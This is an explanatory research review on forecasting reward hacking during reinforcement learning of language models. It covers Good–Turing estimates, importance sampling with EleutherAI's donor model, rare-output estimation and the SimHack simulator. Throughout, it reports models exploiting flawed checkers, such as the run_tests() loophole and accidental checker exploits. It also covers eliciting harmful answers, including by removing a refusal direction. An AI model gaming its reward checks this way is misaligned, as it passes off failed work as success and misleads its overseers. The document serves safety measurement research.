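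A forecaster who compared average rewards before training would have missed the exploit. Reading the episodes might have revealed it, because Çağatan and Zhao report that the models discovered the back-and-forth movement as soon as training began. Sampling a stronger model would also have helped. GPT-5-mini fell into the same loop without any training on the game, which the researchers describe as a stable tendency. Its average scores would not have revealed the loop either, since its hidden reward (12.7) was higher than its observed reward (9.4).

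### The Good–Turing estimate

A forecaster can't tell from a list of exploits how much is missing from it. The Good–Turing estimate partly solves this problem. It uses the types of behaviour that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the *missing mass*, which is the probability that the next observation belongs to a type nobody has yet seen.

Suppose a rollout belongs to type j with probability q_j. After n independent rollouts, type j is still unseen with probability (1 − q_j)^n. The average missing mass is therefore the sum over all types of

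q_j(1 − q_j)^n

The probability of seeing type j exactly once is n·q_j(1 − q_j)^(n−1). Adding this over all types gives the average number of types seen once, f_1, and dividing by n leaves the sum of

q_j(1 − q_j)^(n−1)

This is the average missing mass after n − 1 rollouts, which is almost the same as after n. The estimate is therefore

missing mass ≈ f_1/n

If a forecaster samples 10,000 rollouts and finds four types that appear exactly once each, the estimated chance that a new rollout belongs to an unseen type is 4/10,000, or 0.04%. In a run of 256,000 rollouts, an unchanged policy would then produce about 100 rollouts of unseen types. The estimate does not identify these types, and many of them might earn no reward, so the number of exploits among the 100 could be much smaller.

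Four is also a small count. If it follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of rare events usually do, the underlying average could be anywhere from 1.1 to 10.2, which corresponds to between 28 and 262 rollouts. Guarantees that hold for every distribution are much weaker. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound under which the chance that the missing mass exceeds its own average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). For n = 10,000 rollouts and a 5% chance, ε is 1.7 percentage points, more than 40 times the estimate in the example.

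The result also depends on what counts as a type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped language-model outputs by the words they shared. With a strict threshold for similarity, almost every output was its own type, and the estimated missing mass stayed near 100%. With a looser threshold, the same data gave a limited number of types, about 191 for one task and 550 for another. If a forecaster treats every way of tampering with a test as one type, the list will look complete long before anyone has seen every way of doing it.

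### Software testing as the discovery of species

Software testers already use the estimate in *fuzzing*, the practice of running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to find faults. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest, where each input is like an animal caught and each path through the program's code is like a species. Paths the tester has seen only once carry most of the information about unseen paths.

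In one example, Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimated chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The expected wait for a new path had risen from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes, which gave the tester a reason to stop.

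A long rollout, like a program run, can also contain several new behaviours at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give a hypothetical program in which one unusual run reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. After 100 runs, 1,021 pieces have appeared exactly once, so the standard Good–Turing formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, which gives 3%. In tests on real software, their method's typical error was one fifth of the standard formula's. Good–Turing estimates for long rollouts should likewise use the number of rollouts that contain a behaviour seen only once, rather than the number of such behaviours.

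### Why the estimate fails once the policy changes

The derivation assumes that each q_j stays fixed, but training changes these probabilities. If all of a 0.04% missing mass grew 800-fold, as the earlier strategy with 20 choices did, it would become 32%. The original sample contains no information about which unseen types will grow, so it can't be used to predict this increase.

Fuzzers have a milder version of this problem. AFL saves inputs that reach new code and alters them further, so each discovery changes what it samples next. In the image library, Böhme used the first ten minutes of data to predict that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by minute fifteen, but it covered 83.3% because it had adapted. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for fixed sampling substantially underestimate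 the risk that remains when a fuzzer adapts. A tester who relies on them may need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. The researchers developed estimators that allow for this adaptation, but reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, not just which inputs are tried.

No published study appears to have used Good–Turing to estimate the unseen exploits in a reinforcement learning run. The closest applications either use a fixed distribution or study retraining only in theory. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses the estimate to decide which of several fixed sources to sample next, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses it to judge how well data cover the situations a deployed machine-learning system will encounter.

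*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to coding agents. The method gives an upper limit on the probability of a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid however often a developer checks it. Li and colleagues tested it on records of real coding sessions, with failures sorted into 538 categories. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the probability was below 10%. The method can account for a known change in the mix of tasks, but they call the problem "hopeless" if the probability of a new failure can change arbitrarily from one test to the next.

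*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) comes closest to reinforcement learning. It analyses a loop in which a model generates candidates, a checker accepts some, and retraining makes the accepted ones more likely. In the simplest version, each update multiplies a candidate's probability by an exponential of its score, much as the replicator equation does. Candidates found early can then crowd out others so completely that the model may never produce some that it could once have reached. If each update also pulls the model back towards a fixed starting distribution, as GRPO's penalty for drift does, those candidates stay within reach.

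Avestimehr and colleagues point out that Good–Turing, applied to one batch, measures only how varied the current model's output is. A policy that has settled on a single hack would produce almost no types that appear only once, so the estimate would be close to zero even if many other exploits were undiscovered. A developer could repeat the estimate with fresh rollouts at several points in a run, but each result would describe only the policy at that point.

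## Estimating the probability of a behaviour too rare to observe

The simplest way to estimate the initial probability, p, of an exploit on a forecaster's list is to sample rollouts from the starting policy and count how many contain it. A sample of n rollouts contains about np examples, and the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so reducing the relative error to 10% requires about 100 examples. If the behaviour occurs once in a million rollouts, collecting that many examples requires about 100 million rollouts, roughly 19 times as many as DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

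If the behaviour never appears in n rollouts, the sample gives only an upper limit on its probability p, which is about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 10,000 rollouts, that is about 1 in 3,300.

Small samples can miss rare behaviours. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B had the same rate as Llama in the first test but a lower rate, 64%, in the second, so the first test also failed to show a difference between the models.

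### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws rollouts from a different distribution, the *proposal*, in which the behaviour is common, and then corrects for the change. Let π(y) be the probability of rollout y under the policy and q(y) its probability under the proposal. Let E(y) be 1 if the rollout shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ π(y)·E(y) = Σ q(y)·[π(y)/q(y)]·E(y)

The second sum is an average over rollouts drawn from the proposal. A forecaster can therefore draw n rollouts from q, give each one that shows the behaviour a weight of π(y)/q(y), add up the weights and divide by n. This estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every relevant rollout that the policy can.

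Suppose a hack has a probability of 1 in a million under the policy and 1 in 2 under the proposal, and that the ratio of the two probabilities is the same for every rollout containing the hack. Each of those rollouts then has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. A sample of 1,000 rollouts from the proposal contains about 500 with the hack, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of about 3%. Direct sampling would need about a billion rollouts to be as accurate.

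### How a poor proposal gives a confident underestimate

Now suppose the model can also reach the hack by a second route, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the policy but only 1 in a million under the proposal. The true probability of the hack is then 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. If we draw 1,000 rollouts from the proposal, there is a 99.9% chance that none takes the second route. In that case the estimate is still 10⁻⁶, about 100 times too low, and its apparent error is still 3%. If one rollout does take the second route, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 10%, which is about 1,000 times too high. The estimates average out to the true probability only over many repetitions.

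Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two things that a good proposal has to do. If r is the probability of the behaviour under the proposal, the variance of the estimate, relative to p², is

(1/n)·[(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The first term is small when the proposal produces the behaviour often. The second term contains D, the chi-square divergence, which measures how much the proposal's mix of routes to the behaviour differs from the policy's. In the example, D is about 490,000, so the estimate has about 100 times the variance of direct sampling even though the proposal produces the hack about 5,000 times as often as the policy does.

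The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw², doesn't reveal the problem. It falls when a few large weights dominate the total, but in the example the 500 or so observed weights are all equal, so it is as high as it can be. As Yang and colleagues point out, we can't tell from the observed weights that a proposal covers routes it has not produced.

For the same reason, importance sampling can't improve on the 3/n limit without some independent reason to think that the proposal covers the main routes. A forecaster could draw a share α of the rollouts from the policy itself, so that no weight exceeds 1/α. But unseen routes could still have a total probability of up to about 3/(αn), which is higher than the 3/n limit from direct sampling.

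Long rollouts make coverage harder, because a rollout's weight is the product of its per-token probability ratios. An agent repairing software may use 131,000 tokens in an episode. If the policy gives each token a probability just 0.01% higher than the proposal does, the weight is about 490,000.

### EleutherAI's donor model

In a 2026 study, EleutherAI tried importance sampling on its collection of coding problems with exploitable checkers, which by then numbered 1,200. It trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples of 14 exploit types and tracked how often the model used ten other types during training. For the proposal distribution, it needed reasoning that led to an exploit but that the model could plausibly have written itself.

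EleutherAI got this reasoning from a *donor*, a second copy of GPT-OSS-20B that it fine-tuned on solutions using the ten tracked exploit types, without any reasoning. When the donor was allowed to reason, it still produced exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally included an explicit intention to exploit the checker. Because the fine-tuning had not directly changed how the donor reasoned, EleutherAI expected the donor's reasoning to remain natural for the model under study.

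The researchers started the model's reasoning with the first few words of the donor's reasoning and let the model finish. They weighted each resulting exploit by the probability of those words under the model divided by their probability under the donor. Only those words came from the donor, so the weight was a product of a few ratios instead of thousands.

Longer openings led to exploits more often but were far less likely to occur naturally. At the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), five-word openings led to exploits 4.1% of the time and 100-word openings 18.6% of the time, while the log-probability of the opening fell from about −16 to −146.

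For comparison, EleutherAI measured the true rates directly by sampling 64 completions per problem at the first five checkpoints in the table and three per problem at the others.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 97,000 times too low |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 90,000 times too low |
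| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 times too high |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is uncertain because it comes from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty is tiny compared with the 97,000-fold gap between the estimate and the measured rate. A forecaster who trusted the first estimate would have given a run of 256,000 rollouts less than a 0.1% chance of containing any exploit, whereas at the measured rate it would contain about 74.

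The later estimates are much closer to the measured rates, and EleutherAI describes them as converging. But the last three are above 1, which is impossible for a probability and suggests that a few large weights dominated the totals.

Four exploit types never appeared in direct sampling before checkpoint 25. When they did appear, their estimated rate of 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ closely matched the measured rate of 9.9 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate at checkpoint 1 was 1.7 × 10⁻¹², which nobody can check, because direct sampling found no such exploits in about 4,000 completions across 62 problems and so only puts an upper limit of about 1 in 1,300 on the rate. EleutherAI says it can't rule out that the method does better or worse when exploits are too rare to measure.

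### Accidental exploits

To find out why the early estimates were so low, EleutherAI searched the reasoning in the naturally occurring exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

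Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code the checker wrongly accepted. The donor's openings steered the model towards a deliberate exploit from the first words, so they did not cover the way the model usually reached exploits at that stage. A word search is a crude test, since a model can plan a hack without using any of these words, but the change between checkpoints 15 and 44 is large.

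The same mismatch could mislead a forecaster in reinforcement learning. The reward depends on whether the code passes, so training would strengthen an accidental exploit as readily as a planned one. A proposal built around a model that intends to cheat would miss the rollouts with accidental exploits, which are the most likely to start this reinforcement.

### Predicting which exploits emerge

The estimates were poor as probabilities, but their trend over the first few checkpoints may still be informative. EleutherAI tried to predict which exploit types would exceed a 10% rate before the end of training. For each type, it fitted a line to the estimates against the logarithm of the checkpoint number and used the slope as a score. Six of the 16 cases went on to exceed 10%.

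The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one has 1.

| Basis of the score | Checkpoints up to about 5 | Checkpoints up to about 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Openings from the GPT-OSS donor | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Openings from a donor of another family (Qwen 3 8B) | 0.63 | 0.82 |
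| Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of sample exploits, without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

EleutherAI warns that the task was probably too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a control model that had trained on ordinary coding and mathematics data and never learned to exploit anything. Separating these from the positive cases mostly means distinguishing a model trained on exploits from one that wasn't. The other two negative cases came from the exploit-trained model. A random ordering of that model's eight exploit types would put both negatives last 1 time in 28, so even the perfect result is weak evidence that the method can predict which exploits will emerge within one run.

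The small number of cases also makes the methods hard to compare. With six positive and ten negative cases, an uninformative score would have an AUC below 0.35 or above 0.65 about a third of the time. Direct sampling was already finding some exploits at the same checkpoints, but EleutherAI doesn't report how well counting them would have predicted the outcomes.

The biggest caveat is that EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning was cheaper and gave smoother learning curves, and EleutherAI's reinforcement learning software had problems with the model. Fine-tuning trains the model on supplied examples, so it can learn an exploit it would never have produced by itself. In reinforcement learning, the policy has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. The experiment therefore leaves out the discovery stage, when a rare behaviour's initial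 probability matters most.

### Other ways to estimate rare outputs

The probabilities of the exploits EleutherAI studied were unusually hard to estimate, because each exploit was a whole program that the model reached through a chain of reasoning. Other researchers have had more success with simpler behaviours.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines one of the simplest cases. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a given token the top choice of a model with one, two or four layers. The model always chose its most probable token, so only the input was random. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls, too few for direct sampling to produce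 most of the tokens even once.

Two of their methods used importance sampling, with proposals that favoured inputs likely to produce the token. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activations. The better of these split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, assumed the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate, but it only works if examples of the behaviour can be found. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

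The choice of error measure affects such comparisons. Wu and Hilton used a loss that is undefined when the estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues against this adjustment because it requires the probabilities that the method is supposed to find. Squared relative error has a different flaw, which Yang and colleagues describe. An estimate ten times too high has an error of 81, but an estimate of zero has an error of only 1, so this measure can favour methods that miss rare behaviours altogether.

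Angell and colleagues estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They built their proposal using *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations, in this case to make refusal less likely. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they mixed the steered model's token probabilities with the original's and switched back to the original model after a set number of tokens. They chose the steering strength, mixture and switching point that brought the proposal closest to the ideal one. Their method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

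The researchers tested single answers from models that don't reason first, and checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request. This check provides little evidence about the accuracy of much lower estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. When another model reworded that request without trying to defeat the safety training, the estimate for the most harmful of 25 versions rose to 1.5 × 10⁻³. Rewording often changed the estimates by several orders of magnitude, so a forecaster should estimate an exploit's probability on the exact prompts that the training run will use.

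Pernice and Aranguri report an even larger saving in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the internal direction responsible for refusals removed. Before sampling each token, they blended the two models' scores for the possible next tokens, with weight α on the original model. They measured how often the blend complied with a harmful request at values of α where compliance was fairly common. The logarithm of this rate fell roughly linearly as α increased, so they extended the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

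The test used requests that the original model had not complied with in 100 attempts. The method had to separate those with at least one success in 100,000 attempts from those with none. It matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and did better than importance sampling. However, the test measures how well the estimates separate the two groups, so estimates that were all ten times too high would do equally well. The importance sampling in the comparison also used the altered model as its proposal without the tuning that Angell and colleagues applied.

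Straight-line extrapolation can miss a second route, just as a proposal can. In the earlier example, the probability of the deliberate-looking route falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in a million as α goes from 0 to 1, while that of the other route rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. If both change smoothly on a logarithmic scale, the second route overtakes the first at around α = 0.74, where each has a probability of about 1 in 30,000. With 100 rollouts at each value of α, a forecaster would see only the first route, and extrapolating from it would give an estimate 100 times too low.

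Yang and colleagues report the largest gains, on the rarest events anyone has checked. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce the behaviour more often, with a penalty for drifting from the original. For events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training of the copy. The models were small, and the event in this test was a particular token appearing within at most 50 tokens of text.

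They chose such events because a different method can measure them precisely. At each position in an ordinary rollout, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the target. Adding up the target's probabilities at every position until it first appears gives an estimate that is correct on average for the chance that it appears at all. Every rollout contributes to the estimate, even if the target is never sampled. Prime Intellect could have used this method for any of its planted words that are single tokens, instead of relying on one to three occurrences in 640 stories. The method may also suit exploits that depend on one unusual token, such as a magic string that a checker accepts.

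For more complex behaviour, Yang and colleagues' method needs a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the behaviour. The signal can be based on something the behaviour requires. For instance, a rigged solution that uses the `run_tests()` loophole has to define a function with that name, so the probability of writing the name could guide the search. The signal should cover all the main ways of producing the behaviour, because training will tend to miss any that it leaves out.

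*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model, without a separate proposal distribution. The method generates many rollouts at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to lead to the rare behaviour. It then copies texts in groups that have few, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same. If 10 of 1,000 equally weighted texts are in a promising group, the method might replace them with 500 copies that share their combined weight of 1%. The estimate is correct on average however the texts are grouped, but bad grouping makes it noisy.

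For toxic stories with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best weighted-ensemble version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping the texts by toxicity score alone made the method less efficient than direct sampling. Its main advantage appeared when the researchers widened the definition of toxicity after sampling. Two methods that rely on proposals, including that of Angell and colleagues, were within 8% of the true value for the original definition but about 60% too low for the broadest one. The best weighted-ensemble versions stayed within about 2%. A forecaster who discovers a new variant of an exploit faces a similar problem, because a proposal built for the old variant may hardly ever produce the new one.

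### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

All these methods except ARC's estimate a probability for one prompt at a time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how high that probability could be among untested prompts. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. In a large set of prompts, much of the risk often comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities.

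To predict these, they used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. For many distributions, ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in a test set. The highest score among n prompts is roughly the one that a share 1/n of all prompts exceed, so they set S(ψ) = 1/n. Solving for the highest elicitation probability, p_max, gives

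−ln p_max = C·n^(−c)

where c = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by 2/3. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

The researchers mainly tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute without sampling. Using 100 to 1,000 test prompts, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. Their forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

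The forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the misses must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Accuracy was better with more test prompts. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, which Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* highlights in its summary, 86% were within one order of magnitude. Overall, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so it more often erred on the cautious side.

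In a separate test, Jones and colleagues forecast the chance that a model responding once to each of up to 500,000 prompts would give the harmful answer at least once. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. The largest forecasts extrapolated across about three orders of magnitude in the number of prompts. The method is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test set because it uses only the top ten scores. It also assumes that the new prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

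Counting only a single fixed answer also defines harm narrowly. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly and counted any response that contained a key term for the substance. The average error for the riskiest prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they excluded any substance for which at least one prompt in a sample of 100 had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more.

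### From a fixed policy to a training run

Estimates for a fixed policy are directly useful at the start of training, when they can supply the initial probability of a listed exploit. The accuracy they need depends on the length of the run. In a run of 256,000 rollouts, an exploit with an estimated probability of 1 in 100 million per rollout has a 0.3% chance of appearing at least once. If that estimate is ten times too low, the true chance is still only 2.5%. For an estimate of 1 in a million, the same error means the true chance is 92% rather than 23%.

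Extreme-value forecasts should also apply to the first few training steps. Developers usually choose the training prompts in advance, so a forecaster can test a random sample of them, which satisfies the assumption that the tested prompts and the training prompts come from the same distribution. The riskiest prompts matter most because the first success is likely to occur on one of them. The forecast extrapolates to more prompts, but it does not predict how elicitation probabilities will change as training continues.

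Importance sampling can also apply to long episodes in which the model uses tools. If the environment behaves the same way for the policy and the proposal, the probabilities of its responses cancel, and the weight depends only on the tokens the model writes. Angell and colleagues describe a similar extension to conversations with a simulated user but did not test it. The practical obstacle is the number of tokens, because small differences between the probabilities that the policy and the proposal assign to each token multiply over the episode.

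A forecaster can track a changing policy by repeating the estimate at each checkpoint. This can take fairly little compute, because the forecaster can reuse saved rollouts from a proposal and only has to recalculate their probabilities under the new policy. But as training continues, the policy may find routes to the exploit that the old proposal hardly ever produces, so the estimate could stay low while the exploit becomes more common. EleutherAI's donor missed the main route even at the first checkpoint.

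None of these estimators uses the training process to predict how likely the behaviour will be at the next checkpoint. EleutherAI's slope extends a trend that has already begun, and the method of Pernice and Aranguri needs a second model in which the behaviour is already common. Even a perfect estimate for the starting policy can therefore be badly out of date within a few hundred steps, as in the earlier example, where training on other tasks made a strategy with 20 choices 800 times more likely.

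## Simulating a training run from smaller runs

One way to predict how training will change a policy is to do some small training runs, measure how behaviour spreads in them, and use the measurements to simulate a larger run before it starts. The forecast has to be a range of outcomes, because repeated runs with the same settings can end differently.

### How much repeated runs differ

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on coding problems with the `run_tests()` loophole. Each run lasted 400 steps, with 16 rollouts on each of 16 prompts per step. They repeated every experiment with ten seeds.

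Before training, this model hacks or tries to hack in about 0.09% of its responses. In preliminary runs, it took 80 to 100 steps to start hacking regularly. At that initial rate, with 256 rollouts per step, an attempt would occur about every four steps, and about 18 would occur in the first 80 steps even if the rate never rose. Most of the delay therefore probably came from slow amplification rather than the wait for a first success.

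On the standard problems, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start, all ten runs ended in hacking. On an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time, only six of ten runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. When Wong and colleagues extended the runs on easy problems to 800 steps, the results hardly changed, which suggests that the other four runs were not just slow to start hacking.

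Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the risk. If six out of ten end in hacking, the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If the two sets of problems carried the same risk, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as ten versus six about 9% of the time. The evidence for a delay is stronger (p < 0.001).

The seed in these experiments also changed the order of the prompts, so some of the variation came from the recipe rather than from sampling. A developer who fixes the order in advance can remove that part of the uncertainty.

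Runs seem to vary less when the hack is already common, because no run then depends on a few lucky successes. Moya and colleagues started GRPO from a model in which 56% of accepted answers were hacks. Each run sampled only 320 responses, yet all five seeds moved in the same direction. On average, the checker accepted 69.5% of answers before training and 99.4% after, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

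### SimHack's model of training

Deng and colleagues at Google Research built a simulator, SimHack, to predict when hacks will first make up half of all rollouts. For each training prompt, SimHack stores only the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack or something else. It doesn't represent the language model's parameters.

A simulated training step starts with the prompts that the recipe schedules for that step. For each one, SimHack draws the planned number of rollouts from the three stored probabilities, which might give 3 correct solutions, no hacks and 13 others. It then uses these counts to update the probabilities for every prompt in the training set, including those that were not in the batch. The update has the form

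S(t+1) ∝ α ⊙ S(t) + β

where S(t) is the table of probabilities at step t. The symbol ⊙ means that SimHack multiplies the tables entry by entry, and ∝ means that it rescales each prompt's probabilities to add up to 1. Both α and β depend on the rollouts drawn at that step. The multiplier α makes an existing behaviour more or less common in proportion to its current probability, much as the replicator equation does. The added term β can raise a behaviour that was almost absent from a prompt, for example because the same behaviour earned reward on a different prompt.

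SimHack applies the update to *logits*, which are logarithms of probability ratios. For each prompt, it calculates two logits from the starting policy, ln(p_correct/p_other) and ln(p_hack/p_other), and keeps both fixed. Training adds an offset to each, and the softmax function converts the sums back into probabilities.

Suppose the starting policy solves a prompt in 20% of rollouts and hacks in 0.1%. If training adds 1 to the logit for correct solutions and 5 to the logit for hacks, the policy solves the prompt 36% of the time and hacks 10% of the time. If the hack's offset then rises to 7.5 while the offset for correct solutions stays at 1, hacks reach 57% and correct solutions drop to 17%. A hack can therefore displace correct solutions even when their offset doesn't change.

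To calculate the updates, SimHack first gives each rollout r an advantage, a_r, using nearly the same formula as GRPO. It also has a *sender* vector U and a *receiver* vector V for each combination of prompt and behaviour. The additive part of the update for behaviour k on prompt i is

b[i, k] = V[i, k] · (average of a_r·U[i_r, c_r])

where i_r is the prompt that produced rollout r and c_r is the rollout's behaviour. SimHack takes the average within each prompt first, then across the prompts in the batch. A second pair of vectors gives the multiplicative part, A, in the same way. The total update to the offsets Δ is A ⊙ Δ + b, which SimHack smooths over recent steps and scales by the learning rate.

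The product V[i, k]·U[j, c] measures how much a rewarded rollout with behaviour c on prompt j strengthens behaviour k on prompt i. It plays a similar role to the coupling kernel of Huang and colleagues, but that kernel compares individual rollouts and shifts as the model changes, whereas SimHack uses one fixed value for each pair of prompt-behaviour combinations. With 992 prompts and two behaviours, there are about 3.9 million such pairs, too many to estimate separately. Using the vectors U and V leaves 7,936 numbers to estimate per dimension.

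All offsets are zero at the start of a run, so the multiplicative part has no effect and every early change comes from b. Only correct and hacking rollouts have sender vectors. Rollouts labelled "other" count only towards the group's average reward, even in the puzzles with visible examples, where some of them earn full reward.

### From reference runs to a forecast

Deng and colleagues estimate the vectors from real training runs, which they call reference runs. At each step, they give SimHack the rollouts that the real run sampled, let it update its probabilities, and compare those probabilities with the mix of behaviours in the real run. They choose the vectors that make the observed behaviour most likely across all steps and reference runs.

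To make a forecast, SimHack freezes the vectors, takes its starting probabilities from rollouts of the target policy, and samples its own rollouts from then on. No real data correct the simulation, so small errors can build up. Repeating it many times gives a distribution of onset steps.

SimHack can simulate a target recipe that differs from the reference recipe. If the learning rate is lower, it shrinks every update in proportion. If there are more rollouts per prompt, it draws more samples, so a rare hack is more likely to turn up. If the prompt order is different, it changes which prompts it draws from at each step. For a larger model, it starts from behaviour measured in that model but keeps the vectors from the small one. This assumes that rewarded behaviour spreads between prompts in the same way in both models.

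### The test on a larger model

The full data set contains more than 19.3 million rollouts from 325 training runs with 33 recipes, and took about 9,000 A100 GPU-hours to produce. For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, all with the same recipe. They then simulated each of eight recipes for Qwen3-4B 100 times and compared the results with ten real runs of each recipe.

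A rival forecast used five real runs of the target recipe. SimHack's prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for the forecast from real runs. SimHack also ranked the recipes by onset more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

| Target recipe | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, new | 13.3% | 16.9% |
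| Random order, same as in the reference runs | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |

Both methods have zero error for the lower learning rate, presumably because none of those runs reached onset. Deng and colleagues record such runs as reaching onset at the final step, which would make all the medians identical. Excluding this recipe, SimHack's average error is still lower, at 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method. SimHack's error was no smaller for the prompt order it had already seen than for the new random order.

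### How a simulator can beat five real runs

A simulator can predict a recipe's results better than five runs of that recipe because the median of five runs is noisy, whereas the median of 100 simulated runs hardly changes from one batch to the next. SimHack may have a systematic bias, but it will still be more accurate if this bias is smaller than the noise in five runs.

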